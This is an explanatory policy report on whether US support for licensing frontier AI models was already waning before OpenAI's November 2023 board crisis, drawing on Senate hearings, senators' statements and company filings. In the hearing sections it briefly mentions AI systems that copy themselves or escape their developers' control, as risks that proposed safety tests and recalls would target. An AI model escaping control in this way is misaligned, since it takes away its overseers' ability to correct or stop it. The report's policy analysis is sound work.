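# Whether US support for frontier AI licensing was fading before the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

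## What is the backlash explanation, and what record would support it?

Frontier AI licensing would require companies to get the government's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models. The proposal came to prominence in the United States in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal agency to issue such licenses, and several senators welcomed the idea. Congress never created the agency, and federal policy has since moved the other way. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 sets up voluntary testing of advanced models and, as Tech Policy Press reported, explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

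The backlash explanation holds that the OpenAI board crisis discredited AI safety advocacy and so caused licensing proposals to stall in Congress. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and the company took him back within five days. Many commentators attributed the firing to people who fear a catastrophe from AI, and some wrote that it had damaged their cause. The crisis can be the main reason licensing stalled only if support for it was still strong on November 16. If senators and companies had already begun to back away, or if only a handful of them had ever supported licensing, something else must have been the main reason.

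### Licensing and its milder relatives

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, usually among the most expensive to train. Under licensing, a developer needs government permission to train or release such a model, and the government can refuse or withdraw that permission, as a state can with a driver's license.

A license could be required to release a model or to train one. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 policy paper, compares a license to deploy a model widely with the licenses common in other high-risk industries. It also gives a reason to license development: someone could steal or leak a model before its release, and a deployment license would then come too late. A development license is more intrusive because officials would have to decide before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

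Licensing also differs from ordinary safety rules in that it determines who may carry out an activity, whereas a mandatory standard governs how a firm does it. *AI Model Registries* (2024) makes this distinction when explaining why a registry should stop short of licensing. A license can, however, require its holder to meet safety standards. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval schemes for frontier AI, describes a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would require developers to maintain risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting to hold a license.

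Registration is less demanding than licensing. A developer must enter itself or its model on an official list but doesn't need approval to proceed, just as a shopkeeper registers a trade name with the county clerk. A reporting requirement obliges a developer to tell the government about training runs or test results. Banks, for example, must notify the Treasury when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash, but the deposit still goes through. A voluntary commitment is a promise with no legal duty behind it, such as a restaurant chain's pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, though the chain may lose customers if it breaks the pledge.

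Federal testing of frontier models is currently voluntary. By May 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, five companies had agreed to let a Commerce Department center test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed first, followed by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Even voluntary vetting met resistance. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

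The boundaries between these instruments can blur. A registry is in effect a license if using unlisted models is punished and the registry's keeper may remove a model from the list. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call the conventional categories malleable in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Licensing differs from the other instruments because it includes the legal power to refuse, and this distinction is important to much of the history of 2023. A senator who calls for "guardrails" has not endorsed licensing, and a company that switches from asking for licenses to asking for registration has dropped the part of the proposal that could stop it.

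Demand for regulation in general is therefore a poor guide to support for licensing. Two days before the firing, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by the same team as the Guha essay, described the demand for AI regulation as "at a near fever pitch." But it also warned that a licensing regime would take months or years to establish and could let a few well-resourced companies dominate the market.

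### The board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his post as chairman and resigned. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had announced that it was hiring both men. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) recount in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that more than 700 of OpenAI's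 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return and the board's resignation. Sutskever also signed it, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part. On November 21 the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and the new directors included Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

### From the boardroom to Congress

The backlash explanation holds that people saw the firing as an act of AI safety advocates, who lost standing when it failed. On this account, lawmakers had taken up licensing partly because such people recommended it, and they then dropped their proposals.

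Journalists made the early parts of this argument within days of Altman's firing. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), last updated on November 21, described a "growing backlash" against effective altruism and its arguments about AI risk. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, part of which gives priority to reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and it had spent the previous year trying to recover from its association with the convicted crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, published in Fortune on November 20, also compared the crisis to the Bankman-Fried scandal. Gizmodo's *After OpenAI’s Blowup* went a little further, suggesting that the directors may have set back their own safety mission and might have started a backlash against the AI ethics movement as a whole.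 Its evidence for a wider backlash was limited to posts on X by "effective accelerationists," who already regarded regulation and safety work as obstacles to progress before the firing.

Semafor and Gizmodo wrote about the technology industry, and neither mentioned Congress or licensing. The claim about legislation is an extension of what they wrote.

Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, a newsletter article of November 20, offers better evidence of a link to Washington. It describes funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation devoted to effective altruism. The foundation had given OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years and had paid $55 million to create the Georgetown center where Toner worked. Washington insiders had told the newsletter's author that scholars at the center had a big influence on White House thinking about AI. Open Philanthropy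 also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was paying the salaries of AI policy staffers in several congressional offices. If the firing did damage safety advocates on Capitol Hill, these ties are a plausible channel, because they connected the same movement to the directors and to some of the aides. The article shows that the ties existed but not that any office changed its position, which it could hardly have shown three days after the firing.

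Two of the directors had clear ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's central institutions. Semafor counted D'Angelo as a third, but the evidence for him was weaker. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and had voiced similar concerns about AI. OpenAI had told a journalist that September that none of its directors were effective altruists.

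Whether the directors acted out of concern for safety is a separate question, and later evidence points mostly to a loss of trust. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development, and that the relationship between Altman and the board had broken down. This conclusion calls for some caution because OpenAI's reconstituted board commissioned the review and used it to endorse Altman. Former directors publicly gave a different account, which the new board was still disputing at the end of May 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

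Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reported Toner's testimony that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to its oversight, not on any single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. Toner had no motive to protect the company that had pushed her out, so her agreement with WilmerHale on the central point carries weight. Still, the two accounts are not sharply distinct, because the board's one task was to keep a powerful technology safe, and a chief executive who resists oversight is arguably a safety problem.

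This correction does not rule out the backlash explanation, which depends on what people in Washington believed in November 2023. The view that the board fired Altman over safety was widespread then. The Daily Beast titled its article *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. The Understanding AI article assumed that the four directors thought they were protecting humanity. Gizmodo noted that people at the company either kept silent about the reasons or denied that safety was involved, but it still adopted the safety explanation.

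The next step in the explanation is a fall in the advocates' standing, but they could have lost standing in Silicon Valley without losing it in the Senate. In May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) reported that accelerationists had won in the industry, though it added that the people worried about extinction, along with those worried about bias and misinformation, "still have some footholds in Washington." On October 17, 2023, a month before the firing, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) discussed a critical Politico report on the effective altruism movement's influence over AI policy. Any congressional aide who grew wary of effective altruists that autumn therefore also had a reason that predated the firing.

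### The opposite reading

Other observers drew a lesson that favored legislation. Lostri and colleagues, writing for the legal site Lawfare on November 28, argued that meaningful self-regulation, "especially through clever corporate forms, is a chimera." OpenAI had accepted tighter constraints than most companies do. Its directors owed their duty to a mission, they could dismiss the chief executive, and the company had warned investors that they might lose everything. Semafor reported that Microsoft's president had cited the nonprofit structure earlier that month as a reason to trust OpenAI over competitors such as Meta. When the directors used their power, staff and investors undid the decision in less than a week. On this view, only the government can restrain a company with so much money at stake.

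Lostri and two colleagues supported the argument with the history of cybersecurity. For decades US officials relied on voluntary frameworks while software companies shipped insecure products, because careful design cost money and earned them little. The Biden administration eventually concluded that the voluntary approach had failed and called for holding software makers accountable. Lostri and colleagues argued that AI developers face the same incentives.

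Some people on the safety side said much the same. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to effective altruist causes, told Semafor that the crisis exposed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. Semafor presented the remark as part of the backlash, but it better supports the case for law. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Senator Amy Klobuchar also took the turmoil as a sign that guardrails were needed, according to Axios' *Klobuchar* (2023).

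Both readings start from the board's defeat, but they differ over why it lost. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023) recorded both reactions on November 21, with accelerationists scorning the directors and their opponents calling for rapid regulation. If the directors lost through bad judgment, the episode counts against people like them, but if no board could have won, it counts against leaving oversight to companies. A senator could draw both conclusions, distrusting effective altruists while wanting a law even more.

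The opposite reading also has a gap, because Lostri and colleagues expressly declined to say what regulation should look like. A duty to report test results, or a rule making developers pay for the harm they cause, would satisfy their argument as well as a license would. The crisis could therefore have strengthened the general case for regulation without changing support for licensing.

### Three patterns and four indicators

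Support for licensing could have followed several courses in 2023, and three of them bear on the backlash explanation.

In pattern A, support rises from May until the firing and then falls. This is the course that the explanation requires.

In pattern B, support is already falling before November 17. The economist Tyler Cowen proposed a similar timeline in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024). He thought the movement probably peaked in March 2023, with the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. But Cowen was writing about a movement and its ideas, not licensing in particular, and Altman asked for licensing two months after that supposed peak. Cowen's date therefore can't be used to establish when support for licensing began to fall.

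In pattern C, a few committed sponsors back licensing before and after the firing, and the coalition around them never grows. Support does not fade much, because there was little to begin with.

Four indicators can help to tell these patterns apart. The table sets out what to expect from each.

| Indicator | Pattern A: rise, then fall | Pattern B: earlier decline | Pattern C: narrow throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
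| Lawmakers' statements | More members endorse licensing each month until mid-November; afterwards they go quiet or recant | Endorsements thin out over the summer and fall, and early supporters turn to milder measures | The same few members endorse licensing before and after; the rest never commit |
| Company positions | Leading developers support licensing until the firing and retreat after it | Developers soften their requests before November | Developers disagree from the start and mostly stay where they are |
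| Bill progress | Licensing bills gain sponsors and committee action, then stop | Sponsors weaken or shelve licensing provisions before November | Outlines and perhaps a bill appear, and no committee votes on licensing in either period |
| Breadth of the coalition | New committees, party leaders and outside groups join until the firing, then leave | Early allies drift away before the firing | The circle stays about the same size |

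Lawmakers' statements are the easiest evidence to find but also the easiest to misread. They should count only if they mention licensing or an agency that could refuse permission. Praising a witness who proposes licensing is weaker evidence of support than endorsing the proposal, which is weaker than signing on to a bill.

The choice between patterns B and C depends a good deal on that ranking, because the level of support in the spring matters as much as its direction in the fall. Counting every friendly remark from May 2023 as support gives a broad coalition that later shrank, while counting only sponsors gives a small, stable group.

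Support from a leading developer can help or hurt a licensing proposal. It shows that at least some of the firms licensing would bind can tolerate it, but it also invites the charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it is meant to control, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. In a November 21 report on Altman's standing in Washington, Axios (2023) noted that some people there had scrutinized licensing on this ground. OpenAI's enthusiasm could therefore lose the proposal votes, so company positions need to be considered separately from lawmakers' reactions to them.

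A record of bill progress should distinguish bills from frameworks, which are published outlines of what a law should contain. Congress cannot vote on a framework. A bill has a text and a number. After a member introduces it, other members can sign on as cosponsors, and a committee may hold hearings and then vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Each of these steps takes more commitment from supporters than a speech does, so it is better evidence of support.

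Breadth is probably the most informative of the four. Two active senators can produce many statements, hearings and press releases, which may look like momentum. But passing a law requires support from other committees, both parties, party leaders and the House of Representatives. It also requires consent, or at least silence, from those a license would burden, including small companies and the developers of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A revocable license is hard to apply to open models because thousands of people may already have copies by the time it is revoked.

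### Limits of the test

The crisis cannot have caused a decline that began before it. It could still have deepened that decline, and under pattern C it could have prevented a widening that would otherwise have come in 2024. Detecting either effect would mean comparing what happened after November 17 with what would have happened without the firing, and the public evidence contains only a few data points on each side of that date.

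A drop in support after the firing would not prove the backlash explanation either. President Biden had recently signed an executive order that Fox News' *Congress AI concerns would make Orwell blush, after Sam Altmans testimony* described as meant to be a first step in regulating the industry, and Britain had hosted an international AI safety summit at the start of the month. Those events alone may have made some lawmakers feel less urgency. Comparing licensing with AI proposals unconnected to safety advocates, such as bills on discrimination or deceptive media, would help test the explanation. A backlash against the advocates should have hurt licensing more than the other proposals. If Congress neglected them all equally, that would suggest it had moved on to other business.

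Congress's failure to pass a licensing law is weak evidence about whether support was rising or falling, because technology proposals with wide support have also died there. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) observed that Congress has a history of getting bogged down on technology, including privacy, social media and AI. A loss of cosponsors, or a rewrite that replaced licensing with reporting requirements, would be stronger evidence that support was falling.

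Some of the most important conversations took place in the nine AI Insight Forums, closed Senate meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened between September and December 2023, before and after the firing. Outsiders know about them from written statements and what participants chose to tell reporters afterwards. A senator's attendance at a forum doesn't show that they agreed with anything said there.

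Single quotations deserve similar caution. Shortly before the firing, Altman told the podcast "Hard Fork" that he had "sort of become a villain" for asking Congress to regulate only the most capable models, a remark that Axios reprinted on November 21. The remark is consistent with a decline before the crisis, but equally consistent with many people having disliked the proposal all along, and Altman had an interest in how the story sounded. In the same article, an unnamed Democratic staffer said that Altman's departure would not change the work of policymaking, but this was one aide's forecast, made before Altman returned. On November 28, Axios was still reporting that few lawmakers had commented on what the turmoil meant for AI safety. Their silence could mean that the firing had not moved them or that they preferred not to explain how it had.

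## How much support did licensing have in Congress from May to August 2023?

Two senators endorsed licensing on May 16, 2023, the day Altman proposed it to them. By the end of July, at least two more had endorsed it, including Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the panel that had invited Altman. Support therefore grew over the summer, but from a very low starting point. The best evidence is the official record of two hearings held in May and July by the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law.

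### What Altman and his fellow witnesses proposed

Thirteen senators attended the May hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nine were among the subcommittee's eleven members. The other four sat only on the full Judiciary Committee: its chairman, Richard Durbin; its senior Republican, Lindsey Graham; Cory Booker; and Peter Welch. The senators heard from Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI systems.

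In his opening statement, Altman raised licensing tentatively, saying that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. He was firmer when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to name two or three reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. His third proposal was independent audits, to avoid relying only on what the company or the agency said about compliance.

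Altman's answers to other senators showed that he wanted the license to cover little at first. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he had future systems in mind, as the industry headed toward artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where a law should draw the line, Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power used to make a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the line by dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Startups, researchers and open-source developers below the line could work under lighter rules. Altman was in effect asking for an agency to license products that did not exist yet, while many of the senators' questions concerned harms they could already see, such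 as election misinformation and imitations of musicians.

Marcus wanted a different kind of license from Altman's. He told Kennedy that he wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for new medicines. He told Hirono that a developer would have to argue that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and that qualified outside scientists would check the argument before the developer got its license. He thought anything offered to 100 million people needed outside review, which would have covered a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT whether or not it crossed one of Altman's thresholds. Marcus also wanted the agency to monitor products after their release and have the authority to recall them. Kennedy was friendly about the FDA idea but didn't commit himself, saying, "I'm not sure I agree with it, but that's a good one."

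Montgomery offered an alternative that IBM called precision regulation. Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, which the law would have to define clearly. Companies would have to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess its likely effects, including bias. When Graham pressed her on whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." He also asked about licenses, and she said that some AI tools might need one. Later she told Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a nimble monitoring agency, so her opposition was softer than Graham's questioning made it appear.

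Hirono said the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she didn't see how IBM's approach of basing rules on use would distinguish the two. This is a good argument for regulating general-purpose models directly, but it doesn't settle whether the rules should include a license.

### How the senators responded

The table sorts the thirteen senators by what they said in the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript about a new agency or licenses.

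| Response on May 16 | Senators | Main remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed licenses | Graham, Welch | Both wanted a new agency and compared AI with nuclear power, where builders need a license |
| Favored an agency but did not endorse licenses | Durbin, Booker | Durbin hoped for "a great U.S. agency"; Booker compared AI with cars, which several agencies regulate |
| Curious | Kennedy, Hirono, Ossoff | They asked which rules to adopt, what a licensing scheme would look like and which systems it would cover |
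| Doubtful | Blumenthal, Hawley | Blumenthal warned that agencies fail without resources; Hawley preferred lawsuits |
| No stated view | Blackburn, Coons, Klobuchar, Padilla | They concentrated on subjects such as privacy, copyright, elections and languages other than English |

Graham gave the clearest endorsement. He argued that statutes, courts and agencies are the time-tested ways to protect consumers from a product. Because AI had no statute of its own and he was unsure how much the courts could do, he wanted "an agency that issues them a license and can take it away." He thought the threat of being put out of business would give companies a reason to behave. Welch also wanted a licensing agency, because his experience in both chambers had convinced him that Congress could not keep up with technology. "You don't build an AI system without getting a license," he said. He also asked the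 witnesses what dangers an agency would bring. Altman said that the US could lose ground to China and that the burden could be too heavy for small companies, and Marcus added regulatory capture.

Durbin's and Booker's remarks count as support for only half of Altman's proposal, the agency. Neither man spoke in favor of licenses, and an agency can do many other things, including collecting reports and investigating accidents. Durbin called it historic that companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them," and he hoped Congress would create an agency. But he doubted that the government could respond quickly and with enough expertise, and he pointed out that a US agency would have no power over systems built abroad. Booker was more confident and saw cars as a model, since the government had created or assigned several agencies to deal with their dangers.

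Of the members who were curious about licensing, Hirono came closest to endorsing it. She couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology, and she told Altman that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing. But when he argued that much more powerful systems would justify a license, she said she agreed. She ended by warning that any licensing scheme would need "a lot of thought."

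The two senators who later did the most to promote licensing were both doubtful in May. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had been his state's attorney general for twenty years, was concerned about enforcement. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He also said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. At the end of the hearing, he conceded that Congress's slowness might be a reason to have a new agency.

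Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought an agency might work but expected the industry to capture it, as he believed had happened to other agencies for a hundred years. He asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" and proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law had many gaps. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself, giving the example of a $100 billion suit against IBM.

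Some accounts of the hearing made support for licensing sound broader than it was. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that members of Congress had openly supported an agency to monitor and license AI, and named Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as backers of the agency. All four wanted an agency, but only Graham and Welch called for licenses. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), published the day after the hearing, reported that "several senators" saw merit in licensing as long as it spared open-source models and small businesses. That count is high, and it was Altman who asked to spare open-source models. *Oversight of AI*, a summary by another law firm, Gibson Dunn, was closer to the transcript. It reported that senators and witnesses generally agreed that the government should regulate AI but differed over how and how far.

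### Hawley changes his position

Hawley endorsed licensing on June 7, three weeks after the hearing, when he published five principles for AI legislation. The fifth, as quoted by Fox News, would "require generative entities working on generative AI models to obtain a license." His office's announcement, *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), stressed privacy, protecting children and keeping the technology away from foreign adversaries. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that he was circulating the principles to colleagues.

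That sentence set no capability threshold and named no agency to issue the license. Taken literally, it covered a two-person startup as well as OpenAI, so it was broader than Altman's request, and it was much less developed. Still, Hawley's position had changed. In May he had offered lawsuits as his alternative to an agency, and now he was asking his colleagues to consider a license as well.

Lawsuits remained Hawley's first choice. A week after he issued the principles, he and Blumenthal introduced their first joint AI bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. According to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), another release from Hawley's office, the bill would deny that protection to AI companies in cases involving generative AI and let people harmed by the technology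 sue in state or federal court. On June 29, The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley’s solution to concerns about artificial intelligence?* (2023) quoted him calling an individual right to sue "a powerful way to check the company's power" and generally more effective than the administrative route.

By July he had discussed licensing with Blumenthal, and he told Axios he wanted "more of a disclosure regiment," with some guardrails that a company would have to meet to get the license. He did not want "some hugely onerous regime" that only the largest corporations could satisfy, because AI already threatened to transfer power to them. Blumenthal told Axios that there was a way to let companies with fewer resources comply, but he didn't say what it was.

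Hawley's description leaves some doubt about how much licensing he supported. A license that a company can get simply by disclosing information is close to registration, and he didn't explain how strict the guardrails would be or who would enforce them.

### "Gaining steam," but not with the leadership

In the July 10 article that carried Hawley's comments, Axios wrote that licensing was "gaining steam in Congress." This is the strongest contemporary evidence of rising support. Axios was right that support was growing, since Hawley and Blumenthal had both been doubtful in May but by July were discussing with each other how a license might work.

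The judgment is much weaker as a measure of how much support licensing had. Hawley and Blumenthal were the only lawmakers in the article who discussed a licensing regime on its merits, and they already worked together on a subcommittee. Part of the apparent momentum came from outside Congress, including Altman's testimony and a Microsoft blueprint that proposed licenses for highly capable models. The article also gave a good deal of space to companies and experts who objected.

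Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had not taken up licensing. On June 21 he launched his plan for AI legislation, the SAFE Innovation Framework, in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The law firm Mintz (2023) listed the framework's principles as security, accountability, protecting the country's foundations, explainability and innovation, and the topics for the planned AI Insight Forums as innovation, intellectual property, national security and privacy. Neither list included licensing. At a press briefing the same day as the speech, Schumer explained the framework's name by saying that "innovation must be our North Star" (Rev, *Chuck Schumer Talks About the Importance of Understanding AI*, 2023).

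Schumer's framework didn't exclude licensing, which could have fitted under security or accountability. Senator Todd Young, a Republican whom Schumer had chosen to help steer the Senate's work on AI, told Axios that the aim was to provide a general framework and "allow the committees of jurisdiction to work their will." The launch therefore doesn't show whether Schumer supported or opposed licensing. But the most powerful member of the Senate was able to present his program for AI, five weeks after Altman's testimony, without making licensing one of its principles.

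### The hearing of July 25

In his opening statement at the subcommittee's July hearing, Blumenthal announced his own change of mind. "I've come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency," he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). He then listed standards on which he thought the two parties were reaching consensus, starting with "a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development." He also wanted independent testing, limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and more transparency.

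Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them unspecific and unenforceable. He had turned his concerns from May into conditions for the new body. He cared less about its name than about its enforcement power and resources, and he wanted private lawsuits as a check in case the industry captured it. He also expected the body to fund research into countermeasures against AI systems that escape control.

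Two of the three witnesses supported licenses. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the Université de Montréal, called for licenses that would require developers to evaluate and reduce potential harm and to allow independent audits. He argued that Congress needed an agency because nobody could yet write into law the rules that AI would need in one, two or three years. A single agency could also represent the United States in negotiations with other countries. He calculated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely to appear. He didn't explain the calculation at the hearing, so the figure is best read as a sign of how strongly he believed in regulation.

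Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, endorsed licensing, a national agency, outside testing and an international body in a single sentence. He put more effort into a proposal to force companies to withdraw systems that break certain rules, for instance by copying themselves or helping terrorists build biological weapons. A company would have to keep its system off the market until it could show that the violation would never happen again. Because this could ruin a company, Russell thought it would give companies a strong incentive to understand their systems before selling them. Unlike licensing, which is meant to stop a dangerous product from being released, a recall happens after the release.

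Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, never asked for a license by name, but his proposal came close to one. He said new models should have "to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, including tests by national security experts in government. If officials can block a model that fails, its developer effectively needs their permission to release it. Amodei described the best case as "basically prior restraint." He was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency should run the tests, but he wanted it done fast because he feared that within two to three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. He also warned that without better ways to measure risk, regulation would become "a rubber stamp." The warning applies to any licensing system, since officials can't sensibly refuse a model without a reliable test of its dangers.

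No other senator at the hearing argued for licensing. Hawley praised the bill on lawsuits as the first bipartisan effort to put safeguards around AI, and called the right to go to court "absolutely critical." According to his office's summary, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his questions dealt with Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains, and the offshoring of jobs. Amy Klobuchar focused on elections and scams, and Marsha Blackburn on privacy and artists' livelihoods. Blumenthal closed by celebrating "bipartisan unanimity," which was about the need for federal guidance rather than licensing.

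Five senators attended, compared with thirteen in May. The drop is weak evidence of declining interest. Blumenthal remarked that many senators were flying back to Washington that day, and Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, had been an unusually strong draw in May. The turnout does suggest that some senators came in May to see Altman rather than to discuss his proposal.

### Four senators and the rest of Congress

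By August, Graham, Welch, Hawley and Blumenthal had endorsed some kind of license for AI. Durbin and Booker favored an agency, and Hirono was open to licensing for more advanced systems. Graham was also working with Elizabeth Warren, and Welch with Michael Bennet, on bills for a broader digital regulator, so interest in a new agency extended somewhat beyond the Judiciary Committee.

These four senators had influence beyond their four votes. Blumenthal and Hawley led the subcommittee and could keep licensing on its agenda. Graham was the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, whose chairman wanted an agency. The group was also evenly split between the parties, which is rare for a proposal to create a federal regulator. If the Judiciary Committee alone could have decided the matter, licensing might have had a reasonable chance of at least a committee vote.

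The Senate Judiciary Committee could not decide on licensing alone, because AI affected the work of many other committees. Blackburn had pointed out in May that the Commerce Committee would share responsibility for privacy and data security. According to CSET, the Georgetown center where Toner worked, its executive director told the House Science Committee in June that the country might need a new organization "to license AI software." That testimony doesn't show that any member of the House had adopted the idea.

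Most members said nothing about licensing, and their silence is hard to interpret. Few had opposed the idea in public, and some might have backed a licensing bill if they had been given one to vote on, but they can't be counted as a coalition. The supporters had not agreed on what they wanted either. Altman wanted licenses for future models above a threshold, Hawley wanted a light license for generative AI in general, and Blumenthal wanted to license companies doing "high-risk" development. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal had introduced a licensing bill that would have forced a choice among these versions.

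Hawley sounded doubtful that he would get majority support. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in July, he complained that during his time in the Senate there had been plenty of talk about Big Tech but "absolutely zero movement" toward putting meaningful legislation on the floor. He asked whether the leaders of both parties would be willing to act on AI.

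## Did AI companies agree on licensing, and did OpenAI's position soften?

AI companies did not agree on licensing. At the May hearing, OpenAI supported it and IBM opposed it. Over the next two months, Microsoft supported it, Google objected to creating a new agency, Stability AI was wary, and Meta took no position. Anthropic asked for mandatory tests that could have worked much like a license. OpenAI did not withdraw its support before the board crisis, but by September Altman was describing a much higher threshold for requiring a license than the company had put in writing in June.

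### OpenAI's proposal in writing

On May 22, six days after the Senate hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post about future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They expected the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing power. This body could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. The acknowledgments include Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman six months later.

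The three founders thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other Internet technologies. They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below the threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits." Altman repeated this point on Twitter the same day, in a message that CriptoTendencias reproduced. He wrote that he was spelling it out to make the proposal "harder to willfully misinterpret," so he evidently felt that some people had already misread him.

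Three weeks later, OpenAI described a national licensing system in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. The NTIA had received more than 1,400 comments by June 12, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models." Developers might first have to register and disclose training runs that they expected to produce such models, to give officials advance notice. They might then need a license to create the models, which could require them to assess risks before release and protect the model against theft. OpenAI added that licensing the providers of computing power could help with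 enforcement.

The comment also included a rough test under which a model would need a license if it was "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe." This threshold would rise as the technology advanced. Read literally, the test would let OpenAI keep selling GPT-4 without a license if it had shown that the model was safe, but would require a license to build a more capable successor.

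OpenAI kept its position flexible by supporting "the development of" licensing requirements and listing the design of a licensing system among the open questions. But it showed no sign of retreating from licensing that month. On June 22, Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, gave Senators Kennedy and Durbin nearly the same answer in writing, adding that Congress would have to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily. He listed registration alongside licensing, as he had in his written testimony in May, rather than as a replacement for it.

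### Microsoft's more detailed plan

Microsoft endorsed Altman's call on May 25. Its *Governing AI* (2023) proposed a new federal regulator and explained what a license might involve. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test the model, with several checkpoints along the way. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model to make sure people could still control it.

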